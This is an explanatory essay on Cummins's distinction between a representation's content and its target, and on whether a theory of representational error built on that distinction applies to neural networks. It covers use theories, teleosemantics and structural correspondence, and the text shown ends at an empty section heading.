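# Content and target in structural theories of representational error, and whether the distinction applies to neural networks

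## What are the content and the target of a representation?

A representation is something that stands for something else, as a street map stands for a city. Psychologists and neuroscientists explain much of what people and animals do by supposing that they have representations in their heads. They say, for example, that a rat finds its way home because something in its brain works rather like a map. Programmers talk about the data in a computer in much the same way. A representation can be wrong, as when a map shows a bridge that fell down years ago or someone mistakes a fox for a cat.

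It is surprisingly hard to say what makes a mental state wrong. If a mental state represented whatever caused it, for example, nobody would ever be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes a case in which a small fox causes Joan to form a belief that cats usually cause. On this theory, the belief represents small foxes as well as cats, so its content is "a cat or a small fox" and Joan has made no mistake.

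In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1996) began with an account of error and then asked what kind of theory of representation would fit it. He treats error as a mismatch between a representation's content, which is what it represents, and its target, which is what it ought to represent on a particular occasion.

### The chess program

Cummins's main example is an imaginary chess program near the end of a game, with a king, a bishop and a knight against a lone king. The program describes positions with a matrix that has one cell for each square of the board. The cell for row 1, column 7 holds the symbol for the enemy king, the cell for row 2, column 6 holds the symbol for the program's bishop, and the cells for empty squares hold zeros.

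To choose a move, the program runs a look-ahead routine, which predicts that the enemy king will move into the corner. There it could have no legal move while not being in check, which is stalemate and would turn a won game into a draw. So the routine considers retreating the program's own king to open up a square, and predicts that the enemy king will move onto that square. These three moves (M) lead to a position P2. To evaluate the retreat, the routine needs a description of P2, but it builds a matrix that describes another position, P3, which happens to be a stalemate. The routine therefore evaluates the retreat as leading to a draw, and the program rejects a good move.

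The matrix is a vehicle, the item that does the representing, considered apart from what it represents. (Cummins calls it a representation.) Its content is P3 because the pieces in P3 stand where the entries in the matrix put them, so P3 satisfies the matrix much as a room satisfies a floor plan. Cummins holds that any vehicle represents whatever shares its structure, a claim that has its own problems. The target is P2, since the routine built the matrix to describe P2 and then used it as a description of P2. Cummins calls the use of a vehicle to represent a target an application. This application is in error because its target does not satisfy the content of the vehicle.

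The matrix itself describes P3 perfectly, and the program could use it without error if a game reached P3. This is why Cummins holds that only applications, not vehicles on their own, are correct or in error.

Content and target also play different roles in explaining what the program did. The target explains why the routine built a matrix at that point in the computation, because the program needed the position after M to compute its next move. But the target cannot explain why the routine built a matrix for P3. To explain that, a programmer would have to trace how the routine filled in the cells and find the step that went wrong.

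### How a target is set

A game program may use a matrix to describe the position after a move M, but nothing in the matrix marks it as a description of that position. The philosopher Ruth Millikan makes the same point about a matrix for the current position in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*. The matrix's entries correspond to features of a possible position, but they don't specify which actual position the matrix is meant to describe, and the program could use the same matrix elsewhere to describe an earlier stage of the game. Something outside the matrix therefore has to determine its target.

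Cummins answers that minds and programs contain mechanisms, which he calls intenders, whose function is to represent certain things. His clearest example is a programming variable. A variable is a named place in memory, and binding a value to it means storing the value there. Suppose the chess program has a variable CURRENT_POSITION. Whenever another part of the program needs the current position, it looks up the matrix stored under that name and treats it as the current position. If a faulty routine has stored a matrix for P3 when the board is in a different position, the program will choose its move as though the board were at P3. The variable's function is still to represent the current position, which is its target, and Cummins remarks that programmers name variables after their targets.

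The target depends on both the variable's function and the state of the world. The function of CURRENT_POSITION is to represent the current position, *whatever that is*, so each time the opponent moves a piece, the target changes although nothing in the program has. Cummins describes vision in the same terms. A simple visual system might have the function of representing the sizes, shapes and distances of nearby objects, in which case its target at any moment is the layout of the surroundings at that moment. The system may contain simpler intenders for edges or corners.

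"Intender" is a technical term, and the chess program has no intentions in the ordinary sense. Millikan calls the word a metaphor, which Cummins proposes to replace with an account of functions, such as what natural selection favoured a mechanism for doing. How a mechanism comes to have one function rather than another is a separate question. It seems easy to answer for the chess program only because a designer decided what each variable was for.

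The target depends on the intender and the state of the world, so it can differ each time a representation is used. Philosophers distinguish a type, such as the letter *e*, from its tokens, the particular *e*'s on a page. On Cummins's theory, the content of a vehicle goes with its type, so every copy of the matrix for P3 represents P3, but only tokens have targets. He illustrates this with one of Pavlov's dogs, Rover, who has learned to expect food when a bell rings. The bell produces in Rover a vehicle that represents food. This vehicle is correct if the intender's function is to represent what is about to happen, but the same vehicle is an error if the intender's function is to represent the sound Rover is hearing.

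A small number of intenders can yield any number of targets, because one intender may depend on another. The move sequence M can itself be a variable, and the look-ahead routine binds one line of play after another to it. Each time, a second variable, POSITION_AFTER_M, has a new target. These targets arise during the computation, so the program doesn't need a separate built-in mechanism for each position it might consider.

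A vehicle can't make intenders unnecessary by naming its own target. Cummins considers a vehicle with the content "The Eiffel Tower is my target". Anyone who has just read that sentence has probably produced such a vehicle. But the mechanism for understanding language produced it, and that mechanism's function is to represent the meaning of the current sentence. The vehicle's target was therefore the sentence's meaning, not the Eiffel Tower.

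For the same reason, a target differs from a referent, which is the thing that a word or other vehicle picks out. Someone looking in a mirror may produce a vehicle that refers to the right hand when the intender's function was to represent the left. If the target were the referent, this would not be an error.

A target is what the vehicle has to match if the application is to be correct, not a second meaning of the vehicle. Cummins warns against describing the content as what a vehicle really represents and the target as what it represents "to the system", because this is easily confused with the difference between what a symbol means in the program's own scheme and what the same symbol would mean in ours. Both of those meanings are contents.

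### Correctness and truth

Cummins gives several reasons not to define representational error as falsehood. The first is that most vehicles cannot be true or false. A matrix of chess pieces, unlike a sentence, can only fit a position or fail to fit it. Asking whether the matrix fits something real does not help either. The target of the look-ahead routine is a position that the game has not reached and may never reach, so even a perfect matrix for P2 might fit no actual board.

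A representation can be true and still be an error. Psychologists have found that people recognise letters more easily in words than alone, and that the same holds for letters in pronounceable strings that are not words. Cummins calls words and these pronounceable non-words together "superwords", so it is true both that letters are easier to recognise in words than alone and that they are easier to recognise in superwords than alone. He then imagines a student who was taught both statements but stored only the one about words. When a multiple-choice question asks which statement best describes the effect, the student picks the one about words, which is true but is the wrong answer.

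Whether the student's statement is a mistake depends on its target. Cummins assumes that the mechanism that produced the statement had the function of representing the best of the available answers. If its function had been to recall any truth about letters, the same statement would have been correct. He also traces the mistake to a single term. When storing the statement, the student used an expression for the class of words where one for the class of superwords was needed. Knowing which things count as words is not enough to determine whether "words" was the right expression to store.

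Conversely, a vehicle can represent something false without being in error. A mathematician who wants to show that there is no largest prime number may begin by supposing that there is one, and then derive a contradiction. The proof works only because the supposition is false, and a mind that represented the truth instead would miss its target. Goals are a more everyday example, since people mostly want things that are not yet the case.

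Cummins calls a match between content and target "correctness", because English has no good word for the opposite of error in this sense. In the next chapter, *More about Error*, he adds that the match usually comes in degrees, which he calls "accuracy". One map of Chicago can be more accurate than another, for example, whereas it makes little sense to call one falsehood more false than another.

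Accuracy in turn differs from usefulness. A small error about a mushroom can be fatal. Someone who confuses mass with weight may get the numbers badly wrong and still judge correctly which of two nearby objects has more mass. A map that leaves out half the streets may be more useful to a driver than a complete one that is unreadable at the same size.

Cummins calls an error forced when the system cannot avoid it because its scheme contains no vehicle that matches the target. The Fahrenheit scale, for example, does not represent ratios of temperatures (80 degrees is not twice as hot as 40), so anyone who uses it for that purpose will go wrong whichever numbers they choose. An error is unforced when a correct vehicle was available but the system produced another, as when a zoologist who knows what a vole is takes one for a mouse. The chess program's error is also unforced, since its matrix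 can describe P2 as easily as P3.

### The content of an application

When the look-ahead routine uses the matrix for P3 to describe the position after M, the program in effect claims that *the position after M is P3*. This false claim leads the program to reject the retreat. The matrix doesn't contain the claim, because it describes only an arrangement of pieces and includes nothing about M or the order of positions. If the same matrix is bound to CURRENT_POSITION, the claim becomes *the current position is P3*. The matrix is the same in both cases, so neither claim can be its content.

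Cummins concludes that applications have contents of their own, which depend on both the content of the vehicle and the target. To apply a vehicle to a target is to take the target to be as the vehicle represents it. An application can therefore have a content that no vehicle in the system has. For example, the chess program might be unable to build a data structure with the content "the position after M is P3", yet it stores that information, and acts on it, by keeping a certain matrix in a certain place.

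This also explains why the theory of error looks so much like the theory of truth. An application is correct exactly when its content is true, that is, when the target is as the vehicle represents it. In the claim "the position after M is P3", the phrase "the position after M" already picks out the target, so someone who considers only that claim will find it false and see no need for a separate notion of target.

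Cummins therefore takes a belief to be an application rather than a representation. On his account, an application's role in the system makes it a belief rather than a desire, and the content of the belief is the content of the application. He contrasts this with a common view, which he attributes to Jerry Fodor among others, that to believe something is to have an internal representation with that content, stored so that it works as a belief.

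Two beliefs with the same content can therefore go wrong in different ways. Suppose one mechanism has the function of representing what is in the basket, and it produces a representation of the cat. Another has the function of representing where the cat is, and it produces a representation of the basket. Both mechanisms yield the belief that the cat is in the basket. Now suppose the cat is under the bed and a shoe is in the basket. Both beliefs are false, but the first mechanism should have produced a representation of the shoe, and the second a representation of the space under the bed. To identify this difference, one has to know how each belief was put together, because the sentence "the cat is in the basket" expresses both.

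Millikan, whose 1984 theory is among those Cummins attacks, finds that his definitions up to this point mostly translate into hers. She uses "isomorph" for what he calls a representation, a thing whose parts can be matched one to one with the parts of something else so that the relations among them are preserved. Her theory calls his applications "intentional icons" or, in certain sophisticated cases, "representations", and she sees no point in arguing over the words. They seriously disagree about whether the way a system is built to read a vehicle helps to settle what the vehicle represents. Millikan thinks it does, but Cummins denies it because he thinks error is possible only if content is independent of use.

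### Neural networks

The chess program is a convenient example because somebody wrote it, whereas nobody writes a neural network in that sense. A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes a new list and passes it on to later layers. The list a layer computes for a given input is its activation. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes the usual way to picture activations. Each unit in the layer supplies one number, which is a position along one axis of a space, so the activation is a point in that space. In a language model, which is a network that processes text, the activations for "country", "town" and "city" might lie near one another and farther from those for "income" and "payment".

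How a layer turns one list into the next depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed while the network is in use. In training, the network produces an output for each of many examples, a formula called the loss measures how far the output is from the desired one, and an automatic procedure adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. Many language models are trained to predict the next word or piece of a word, and the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the one that came next. The people who run the training choose the examples and the loss, but they do not choose what the layers between input and output will compute.

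Researchers commonly use probes to find out what those layers do compute. A probe is a small model trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations. With a network that plays chess, a researcher could record the activations for thousands of positions and train a probe to predict which piece stands on a given square. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry that information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, the researcher can intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes to match.

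*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports probing and intervention experiments on language models that read about very simple situations with a handful of objects. At best, the probes recovered the complete state of the situation 53.8 per cent of the time. The interventions showed only in general terms how the internal states affect what the models do, and did not determine whether a model's wrong predictions come from errors in those states.

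In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah (2022) compares a network's weights to a program's instructions and its activations to the program's memory. A reader of the chess program can learn from the name CURRENT_POSITION what the variable is for, and then check whether the matrix stored there describes the board. Nobody names the variables of a trained network, and researchers have to work out how to divide the activations into variables before they can ask what any of them is for.

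## Must content be independent of use for error to be possible?

Cummins thinks that a system can make representational errors only if its use of a vehicle does not help determine what the vehicle represents, and he rejects nearly every rival theory of content on this ground. Millikan and others think that a vehicle can get its content from its use and still be wrong on a particular occasion.

### The disjunction problem

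If a mental state represented whatever caused it, Joan's belief about the small fox would be about cats or small foxes, so it would not be a mistake. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem (a disjunction is a statement of the form "A or B"). Cummins gives the case of someone who takes a horse for a cow. Suppose a distant horse at dusk causes the state that cows usually cause, which philosophers would write as COW. On the simplest causal theory, COW then means "cow or horse", and each further mistake only adds another item to the list of things that COW represents.

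Defenders of causal theories usually reply that only some causes count. They might say that COW represents whatever causes it at close range and in good light, when the person's eyes are working properly. Only cows cause it then, so its content is "cow", and applying it to the horse at dusk is a mistake. Cummins finds such repairs unconvincing and thinks they share a flaw with theories that hardly mention causes.

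### The argument against use theories

Cummins defines use narrowly. To use a vehicle is to apply it to a target. Given that definition, his argument goes roughly like this:

1. An application is in error when the content of the vehicle does not match the target.
2. So error is possible only if content and target can differ.
3. They can differ only if they vary independently, so whatever fixes the content must be independent of whatever fixes the target.
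4. A theory that derives content from use derives it from the targets to which the system applies the vehicle.
5. Every such theory identifies the content with the target in cases of correct use, and then has to say, without mentioning content, which cases those are.
6. No condition of that kind guarantees that a use is correct, unless it makes correctness trivial.
7. So content cannot depend on use.

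Step 3 is the important one. Cummins writes that error "lives in the gap between target and content", and he criticizes other theories for closing that gap.

Step 5 applies to more theories than the name "use theory" suggests. On a causal theory, the correct uses are those in which a detector succeeds. On Cummins's reading of Millikan, they are those that explain why the mechanism that applies the vehicle survived and multiplied. Perlman (2000), in *Cognitive Science and the Failure to Allow for Error and Misrepresentation*, likewise calls causal, informational and adaptational theories "disguised use theories". In Perlman's view, their defenders merely restrict which uses fix meaning, though they often deny that they hold a use theory.

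### Chess and schess

The argument works best against conceptual role semantics, the view that a vehicle's content is its role in the system's thinking, meaning all the transitions between mental states that it makes possible. Critics often object that two people who differ in a single belief would then share no meanings, because each belief affects what a person can infer from the others. In the chapter after *More about Error*, Cummins defends the view against this objection by arguing that its supporters can count the inferences a system's fixed design allows and ignore its current beliefs. His own objection is that the view leaves no room for error.

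The chess program rejected a good retreat because it had built a matrix for P3 instead of P2. If the matrix's content is determined by how the program uses it, then applying the matrix to the position after M helps determine that content. But then there seems to be no reason to say that the program played chess badly. It may have been perfectly playing "schess", an invented game in which the same behaviour counts as a winning move. On this view, any apparent evidence of a mistake will be at least as good evidence that the observer has misread the matrix.

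A supporter might answer that content depends on ideal use, not actual use. Cummins replies that nobody can tell which uses fall short of the ideal without already knowing whether the game is chess or schess. Equating ideal use with rational use doesn't help, because what it is rational for a system to do depends partly on what it can represent. Also, some of the best representational explanations concern early vision and language processing, which aren't reasoning in the ordinary sense. Ideal use also can't be whatever the system would do with unlimited memory and no breakdowns, because most errors arise when a system in perfect working order has incomplete or misleading information.

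Cummins adds that conceptual role semantics makes explanations empty. Someone might explain the program's move by saying that it took the position after M to be P3. If the content of that state is just a summary of its causes and effects, the explanation amounts to saying that the program gave up the win because it was in a state that leads it to give up the win. He compares this to a chemist who assigns each element a number that summarises what it combines with, and cites the numbers to explain why hydrogen combines with oxygen.

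If every use of a vehicle helps to fix its content, and all uses count equally, then no use can be a misuse. So far Cummins seems right. But the theories that Perlman calls disguised don't count all uses equally, so the argument against them has to rely on step 3.

### Two meanings of "independent"

Step 3 conflates a weak claim with a strong one. The weak claim is that content and target can differ on a given occasion. The strong claim is that no facts about use help fix content. Error requires the weak claim by definition, but it doesn't require the strong one.

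A commuter's usual train depends only on which trains she takes, but she can still take a different one on any given day. Similarly, English speakers gave the word "vole" its meaning by using it, and any of them can still call a mouse a vole by mistake.

A use theory can allow for error if it defines a vehicle's content by only some of its uses. Suppose a system has applied a vehicle *v* to the targets *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ. The theory selects a set *S* of these occasions and defines the content *c*(*v*) by their targets, for instance as whatever those targets have in common. If the system then applies *v* to a new target *t*\* on an occasion outside *S*, nothing in the definition makes *t*\* match *c*(*v*), so the system can be wrong. The theory excludes error only within *S*. If *S* contains every use there ever is, error is impossible, which is the trouble with schess.

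Error is still possible if use also helps to fix the target. The function of an intender and the present state of the world determine the current target, while the vehicle's history might determine its content. Both are facts about use in a broad sense, but they are different facts, so the content and the target can differ.

Cummins comes close to granting this. He notes that one can define correctness by comparing content with target, as he does, or define content by looking at correct uses, as he takes Millikan to do. Either way, he says, error is a mismatch between content and target. His real disagreement is about whether anyone can say which uses belong in *S*, and we cannot settle that by appealing to the concept of error.

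This leaves step 6. Cummins remarks that the history of epistemology should have taught philosophers that nothing guarantees accuracy. But a use theorist isn't offering that sort of guarantee. For many years the metre was defined as the length of a certain metal bar. The bar was therefore exactly a metre long by definition, but people could still measure everything else badly. In the same way, a theory may stipulate that a state's content matches its target on the occasions that gave the state its content. The state is then trivially correct on those occasions, but it could be wrong on any other.

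### What a state does and what it is supposed to do

Teleosemantic theories hold that content depends on functions, usually biological ones. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) lists works by Millikan and Fred Dretske among the first to develop the idea. Both philosophers allow for error by separating what a state does from what it is supposed to do.

Dretske begins with indication. Smoke indicates fire because there is no smoke without fire, so an indication cannot be false. If something else produced the smoke, it did not indicate fire. He accounts for error by adding functions, since a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" still has the function of indicating how much fuel there is, so it misrepresents an empty tank. An animal's internal state can get such a function when evolution or learning makes it control some movement because of what it indicates.

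Papineau's example is the alarm calls of monkeys, which Seyfarth and colleagues described in 1980. The monkeys run into trees when they hear a leopard call, look up when they hear an eagle call, and look down when they hear a snake call. For Papineau, each call is true in circumstances where the hearers' response would help them survive. Suppose a monkey gives the eagle call when only a pigeon is passing. The others look up, but the call is false because it still means that there is an eagle. The hearers' use of the call fixes its content without making the monkeys infallible.

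Dretske and Cummins would describe the fuel gauge differently. For Cummins, the gauge's function sets the target, the actual level in the tank, and the needle's position corresponds to a full tank. For Dretske, the function gives the needle's position its content, "full", which is false because the tank is empty. They agree about what went wrong, but disagree about whether the needle would still represent a full tank if nothing had the function of showing the level.

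Both sides can therefore analyze error in terms of vehicle, target and content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on teleological theories uses this analysis and credits Cummins with the notion of a target. In its example, someone mistakes a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street for a cat. The newspaper is the target, and the content concerns a cat. The analysis does not imply that content is independent of use.

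Millikan finds most of Cummins's definitions in her own theory under other names. She agrees that a vehicle's use determines what it should correspond to, but she means its proper use, which may be quite different from how the system actually uses it. She refers readers to a review by Graham Macdonald for how Cummins misstates her position. If she is right, the theory of content that Cummins attributes to her and attacks is largely his own theory of targets.

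Cummins repeats an objection that Fodor made to teleosemantics. Frogs snap at flies and also at other small dark specks. If most of the specks in a frog's pond are flies, representing specks is as useful to the frog as representing flies, so natural selection does not determine which of the two it represents. Supporters of teleosemantics disagree about such cases. A review of *Teleosemantics*, a 2006 collection edited by Macdonald and Papineau, describes a similar dispute over toads. If content depends on what the toad's feeding system needs, the toad's state should represent prey. Karen Neander argues instead that it represents a certain visible shape, because scientists cite that shape when they explain how the toad's brain works. A toad can be mistaken on either view, but about different things. When a scrap of cardboard with the right shape goes by, the toad makes an error only if its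 state represents prey.

### Explaining success

Cummins's best reply is to concede that error requires only the weak claim and to defend the strong claim with his argument about explanation. Psychologists appeal to representations to explain why animals and people succeed at things. In the 1940s, for example, Edward Tolman proposed that rats find their way around with "cognitive maps". Such a map is useful to a rat because its structure matches the structure of the maze. Cummins argues that if "correct" meant "used in the way that helped the rat's ancestors to survive", the success would explain the correctness, when the correctness is supposed to explain the success.

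A use theorist can reply that the match between map and maze explains why the rat finds the food today, while the history of selection explains why the map is supposed to match the maze. Likewise, evolution made pumping the heart's function, but biologists still think the heart moves blood because its muscle contracts.

Cummins anticipates this reply in a footnote. He argues that if the match alone explains what the rat does, and the map does not count as a representation until it has the right history, then its being a representation is irrelevant to the explanation. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks that history alone explains what the rat does. But his own theory also uses a match to explain behaviour and a function to explain why some behaviour counts as a mistake. The matrix's match with P3 explains which move the chess program chose. To explain why the choice resulted from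 an error, he has to add that the matrix was supposed to describe the position after M, which is a fact about function.

It is also possible that the demand holds for only some representations. Simms (2004), in *Form and Content in Mental Representation*, argues that the line between use and non-use may not be as sharp as Cummins supposes, and considers whether content and use might determine each other. He suggests that some vehicles affect what a system does because of their form, as a map might, while others get their content from the effects they have. He also points out that a theory can deny that use determines content without claiming that resemblance does. A simple symbol might carry its content in the shape that identifies it, although the shape looks nothing like what it stands for.

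### Forced errors and bad reasoning

Cummins also defends his separation of content from use on the grounds that it lets psychologists, for example, draw the distinction in *More about Error* between forced errors, which a system's scheme makes unavoidable, and unforced ones.

Cummins distinguishes both from a failure to exploit an adequate scheme. English grammar, for example, allows any number of clauses to be nested inside one another, as in "the rat the cat the dog chased bit died", but people lose track after about three because their short-term memory is limited.

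First-graders make systematic mistakes on arithmetic word problems. Followers of the psychologist Jean Piaget think these mistakes are unavoidable because young children do not yet have the means to represent such problems. Their opponents think the children have the means but make errors in processing. The two sides can therefore disagree about whether a child has to acquire new ways of representing, a better ability to exploit the old ones, or better inferences. Cummins argues that a use theorist has to dismiss this dispute, since any steady pattern of "mistakes" will show only that the children mean something else by their representations.

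Cummins's other example is the view, which he associates with Kant, that human vision can construct only Euclidean images. Physicists now think that space is not Euclidean, so on this view people cannot avoid misrepresenting its geometry. He says that use theories cannot express this kind of error, because it involves vehicles that never apply correctly.

This is true of theories that can assign a vehicle only contents it has correctly had before. It is less clearly true of Millikan's, because she assigns content to whole schemes. In her honeybee example, rotating the dance by 20 degrees corresponds to moving the direction of the nectar by 20 degrees relative to the sun, so the scheme gives content even to angles no bee has danced. Suppose the nectar is at the top of a tower and no dance in the scheme can express height. A bee that has to represent where the nectar is will then make a forced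 error, even though evolution gave the dances their content through their use. Millikan thinks Cummins needs something like this himself, because it makes little sense to say what a scheme can express without saying how the system is designed to read it.

Separating content from use also lets us distinguish bad information from bad reasoning. A misinformed Sherlock Holmes will accuse the wrong person even though his reasoning is flawless. Cummins gives a more useful example, an excellent planner whose plans for a wedding fail because her memories of her parents are distorted. We can tell whether her planning or her memories are at fault by looking at her other plans. If her planning were at fault, those should go wrong too, whereas distorted memories will affect only the plans that depend on her family's characters. Conceptual role semantics has trouble with this case because it counts the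 planning as part of what the memories mean. A theory that fixes the memories' content by their history avoids this problem.

### Accurate maps and nervous mice

Use theories can allow for degrees of accuracy. If nectar lies 40 degrees from the sun, a bee's dance indicating 45 degrees is more accurate than one indicating 90. Use theories have more trouble distinguishing accuracy from usefulness, which Cummins also calls effectiveness, because a use theorist is tempted to say that the correct use of a representation is the one that works.

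Cummins's example is a field mouse, which runs from hawks and has no need to run from crows. Imagine that 100 birds fly over, 95 of them crows and 5 of them hawks. One kind of mouse has a fast recognition system that picks out every hawk but also takes 40 of the crows for hawks, so it classifies 60 birds correctly. Another kind has a slower system that picks out every hawk and takes only 10 crows for hawks, so it gets 90 right. The slower system is more accurate, but it may still be worse to have, because a mouse that takes too long to recognise a hawk gets eaten. (The numbers are only for illustration. Cummins gives none.)

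He argues that use theories cannot describe this case. The false alarms are part of a policy that kept mice alive, so they are among the uses that explain why the recognition system survived. If adaptive uses are correct uses, then running from a crow is correct, and there were no false alarms.

But Cummins's own footnote to the mouse example suggests an answer. He says he is comparing two recognition systems, not two representations of the same bird. When the bird is a crow, a mouse that represents it as a hawk wastes time and energy. The policy of tolerating such false alarms was adaptive because it made mice run when there was a hawk, not because the false alarms themselves helped. A use theorist can define the representation's content by the occasions on which running helped, so that representing a crow as a hawk counts as an error.

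Cummins also imagines a trout that snaps at every small black particle as if it were an insect. This takes little effort and does no harm if enough of the particles are insects. The same reply applies, because only the insects feed the trout.

Cummins uses another fish example to argue that a representation can be correct without being adaptive. Light bends when it enters water, so an insect above the surface is not where it appears to be from below. Suppose that a trout's jumping routine already compensates for this. If an engineer gave the trout accurate representations of where insects are, the routine would still compensate and the trout would miss. Millikan could say that the ordinary trout represents the insects' positions correctly in a format its jumping routine can read, and that the engineer has merely put them into a format the routine misreads. The example therefore counts against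 use theories only if one already thinks that what a vehicle represents does not depend at all on the system that reads it.

### Unexploited content

Ten years after the book, Cummins, Blackmon, Byrd and colleagues (2006) put forward an argument that does not depend on error. In *Representation and unexploited content*, they point out that a representation may have content that the system containing it cannot yet exploit. They argue that cognitive science needs to allow for such content and that teleosemantics cannot.

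The review of *Teleosemantics*, the collection in which their chapter appeared, illustrates the idea with a topographical map. Someone who has never learned about contour lines can use the map to see that the village is north of the lake, but not how high the village is. The heights are still on the map, and she can read them off the same map once a friend explains the lines.

Cummins had already described a similar case in his 1996 book. Galileo drew figures in which vertical lengths stood for times and horizontal lengths for velocities, so that the area of a figure stood for the distance travelled. The figures were rectangles for steady speeds and triangles for steady acceleration, and he could compare their areas. When the acceleration varied, one side of the triangle became a curve. The area still represented the distance, but mathematicians of the time had no geometrical way to compare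 it with other areas. Cummins also mentions a neural network case. In 1987 Paul Smolensky devised a way for patterns of activation to represent complex structures such as the grammar of a sentence, but how far networks could exploit what the patterns represented remained an open question for several years.

The argument against teleosemantics is that natural selection can favour a brain state for carrying a useful content only if the state already carries it. But on teleosemantic theories, the state has no content until selection has given it a function, so there would be no content for selection to favour. The same reasoning applies to learning, if an animal learns to rely on a state because of what the state represents.

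Teleosemanticists can answer that a useful correspondence comes first, and that it becomes content when producing it becomes the state's function. Similarly, some ancestral organ must have moved fluid before moving fluid was its function. Shea supports this kind of reply in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*. He argues against Fodor's view that people can acquire concepts only by testing hypotheses, using neural networks to show that the development of a new representation need not be explicable by content. Training can adjust a network's weights until a useful pattern of activation appears, whether or not the earlier patterns represented anything.

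A use theorist could also object to the map example. The contour lines show heights because a cartographer drew them for people who can read them, so the hiker's ignorance does not show that their content is independent of all use. A brain structure that nothing has ever used would be a better test, but it is less obvious that such a structure represents anything.

Cummins and his co-authors respond that what they call content, and their opponents call correspondence or information, "ultimately does the work" in cognitive science. The reviewer asks how it could do the work when a representation is wrong. But if a driver in Chicago follows a map of Boston, someone who knows Boston's streets could predict her wrong turns. What the map corresponds to explains her mistakes as well as it would have explained her success in Boston. The prediction does assume, however, that she reads the map in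 the normal way.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "representation". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use it. The paper distinguishes whether a state carries information, whether the information is useful, whether its format is usable, and whether the system actually uses it. For example, the signals leaving the retina carry information about which object someone is looking at, but the brain has to process them heavily before it can use that information. In the loosest sense, which is common in machine learning, any state that carries information is a representation, while many philosophers also require that the system use the information. Williams notes an intermediate position, held by many philosophers who ground content in structural correspondence, which requires the correspondence to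 be exploitable. The hiker's map would meet this requirement even before her friend explained the contour lines, because she was able to learn to read them.

On the loosest sense, though, misrepresentation is impossible. Baker and colleagues imagine a person whose prism glasses flip the image reaching her eyes, so that she reaches left for things on the right. Her visual states carry exactly as much information about where things are as anyone else's, so the amount of information cannot show that she is misrepresenting them. Cummins's theory has a similar consequence for unexploited content. On his theory, a vehicle can be wrong only when a system applies it to a target, so a brain structure that nothing yet uses to represent distances cannot misrepresent them, however badly it matches them.

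## Can structure settle what a state represents?

Cummins rules out use as a source of content, so he bases content on structure instead. On his theory, a vehicle represents everything to which it is isomorphic, and represents each of those things equally. The chess matrix represents P3 because its entries have the same arrangement as the pieces in P3. But whether two arrangements are the same depends on which parts and relations are compared, and his critics doubt that anything except use can determine that.

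### Isomorphism and structural correspondence

Cummins borrows the notion of isomorphism from mathematics without defining it very precisely. Johnson (2002), in *Structural Semantics*, gives a definition that she takes from the theory of measurement. A structure is a set of objects together with some relations among them. Take two structures, ⟨*A*, *R*⟩ and ⟨*B*, *S*⟩, each with one relation that holds between pairs of objects. They are isomorphic if some function *f* from *A* to *B* meets three conditions:

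1. *f* is one-to-one, so it never pairs two objects in *A* with the same object in *B*.
2. *f* is onto, so it leaves no object in *B* without a partner.
3. For all *a* and *b* in *A*, *R*(*a*, *b*) holds if and only if *S*(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) holds.

If the structures have several relations, the third condition has to hold for each pair of corresponding relations. The two relations in a pair can be quite different. In a thermometer, for example, "higher than" among mercury levels corresponds to "hotter than" among temperatures.

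Johnson thinks isomorphism is too strict for a theory of representation, because a vehicle and what it represents often have different numbers of parts. In her example, a single "phone" field in a company's database stands for a whole table of a customer's home, work and mobile numbers. Most maps also leave things out. She therefore drops the first two conditions and keeps the third, which defines a homomorphism. Philosophers often use the looser term "structural correspondence" for any mapping from the parts of one thing to the parts of another that preserves relations among them.

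### A bus line with four stops

A bus line runs from Harbour through Market and Library to Station. Its structure consists of the four stops and the relation "comes before". A map-maker draws four dots in a row, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, related by "is to the left of". There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair the dots with the stops, and only one preserves the order. It pairs *a* with Harbour, *b* with Market, *c* with Library and *d* with Station. The row is therefore isomorphic to the line.

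Now suppose the map-maker means the dots to stand for those same stops but draws them in the order *a*, *c*, *b*, *d*. A passenger who knows what each dot stands for will expect to reach the Library before the Market, so the map seems wrong. But the row is still isomorphic to the line, because pairing *c* with the Market and *b* with the Library preserves the order. If a map is correct whenever it is isomorphic to its target, this one is correct, and so is a map with the dots in any other order. To count the map as wrong, we need a mapping rule that assigns each dot to a stop.

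Some mistakes are possible even without such a rule. Suppose the line is a loop, on which the bus goes from Station straight back to Harbour, and the relation we care about is "is next to". Every stop on the loop has two neighbours, but in a row of four dots the end dots have only one each. No pairing of dots with stops removes this mismatch, so the row misrepresents the loop. It would also misrepresent a line on which three stops branch off from a fourth. With structure alone, then, the row can misrepresent the shape of the line but not the position of a particular stop on it.

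Even the error about the loop depends on reading the third condition in both directions. If neighbouring dots have to stand for neighbouring stops, but neighbouring stops need not have neighbouring dots, then the row fits the loop. It only omits the link from Station to Harbour, so we would call the map incomplete rather than wrong. Whether a gap means there is no road, or only that nobody has recorded one, depends on how people read maps of that kind.

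Adding relations makes more errors of shape possible. Suppose the stops lie 0, 1, 3 and 7 kilometres along the road and the map is meant to be to scale. A map that puts the second dot too near the third is then wrong. No two pairs of stops are the same distance apart, so in an accurate map only one pairing of dots with stops preserves all the distances. This may be why a detailed street map of Chicago seems to fit only Chicago. But exchanging *b* and *c* still makes no difference, because the distances determine only which position on the page corresponds to which stop, regardless of which dot is there.

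Relaxing the correspondence has the opposite effect. A map for an express bus that skips one of four stops might have only three dots. You can pair the dots with stops in the right order in four ways, one for each stop the bus might skip, and nothing in the row of dots indicates which pairing is correct. Johnson's homomorphisms can handle missing detail, but each vehicle then corresponds to more things than it would under strict isomorphism.

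### Newman's problem

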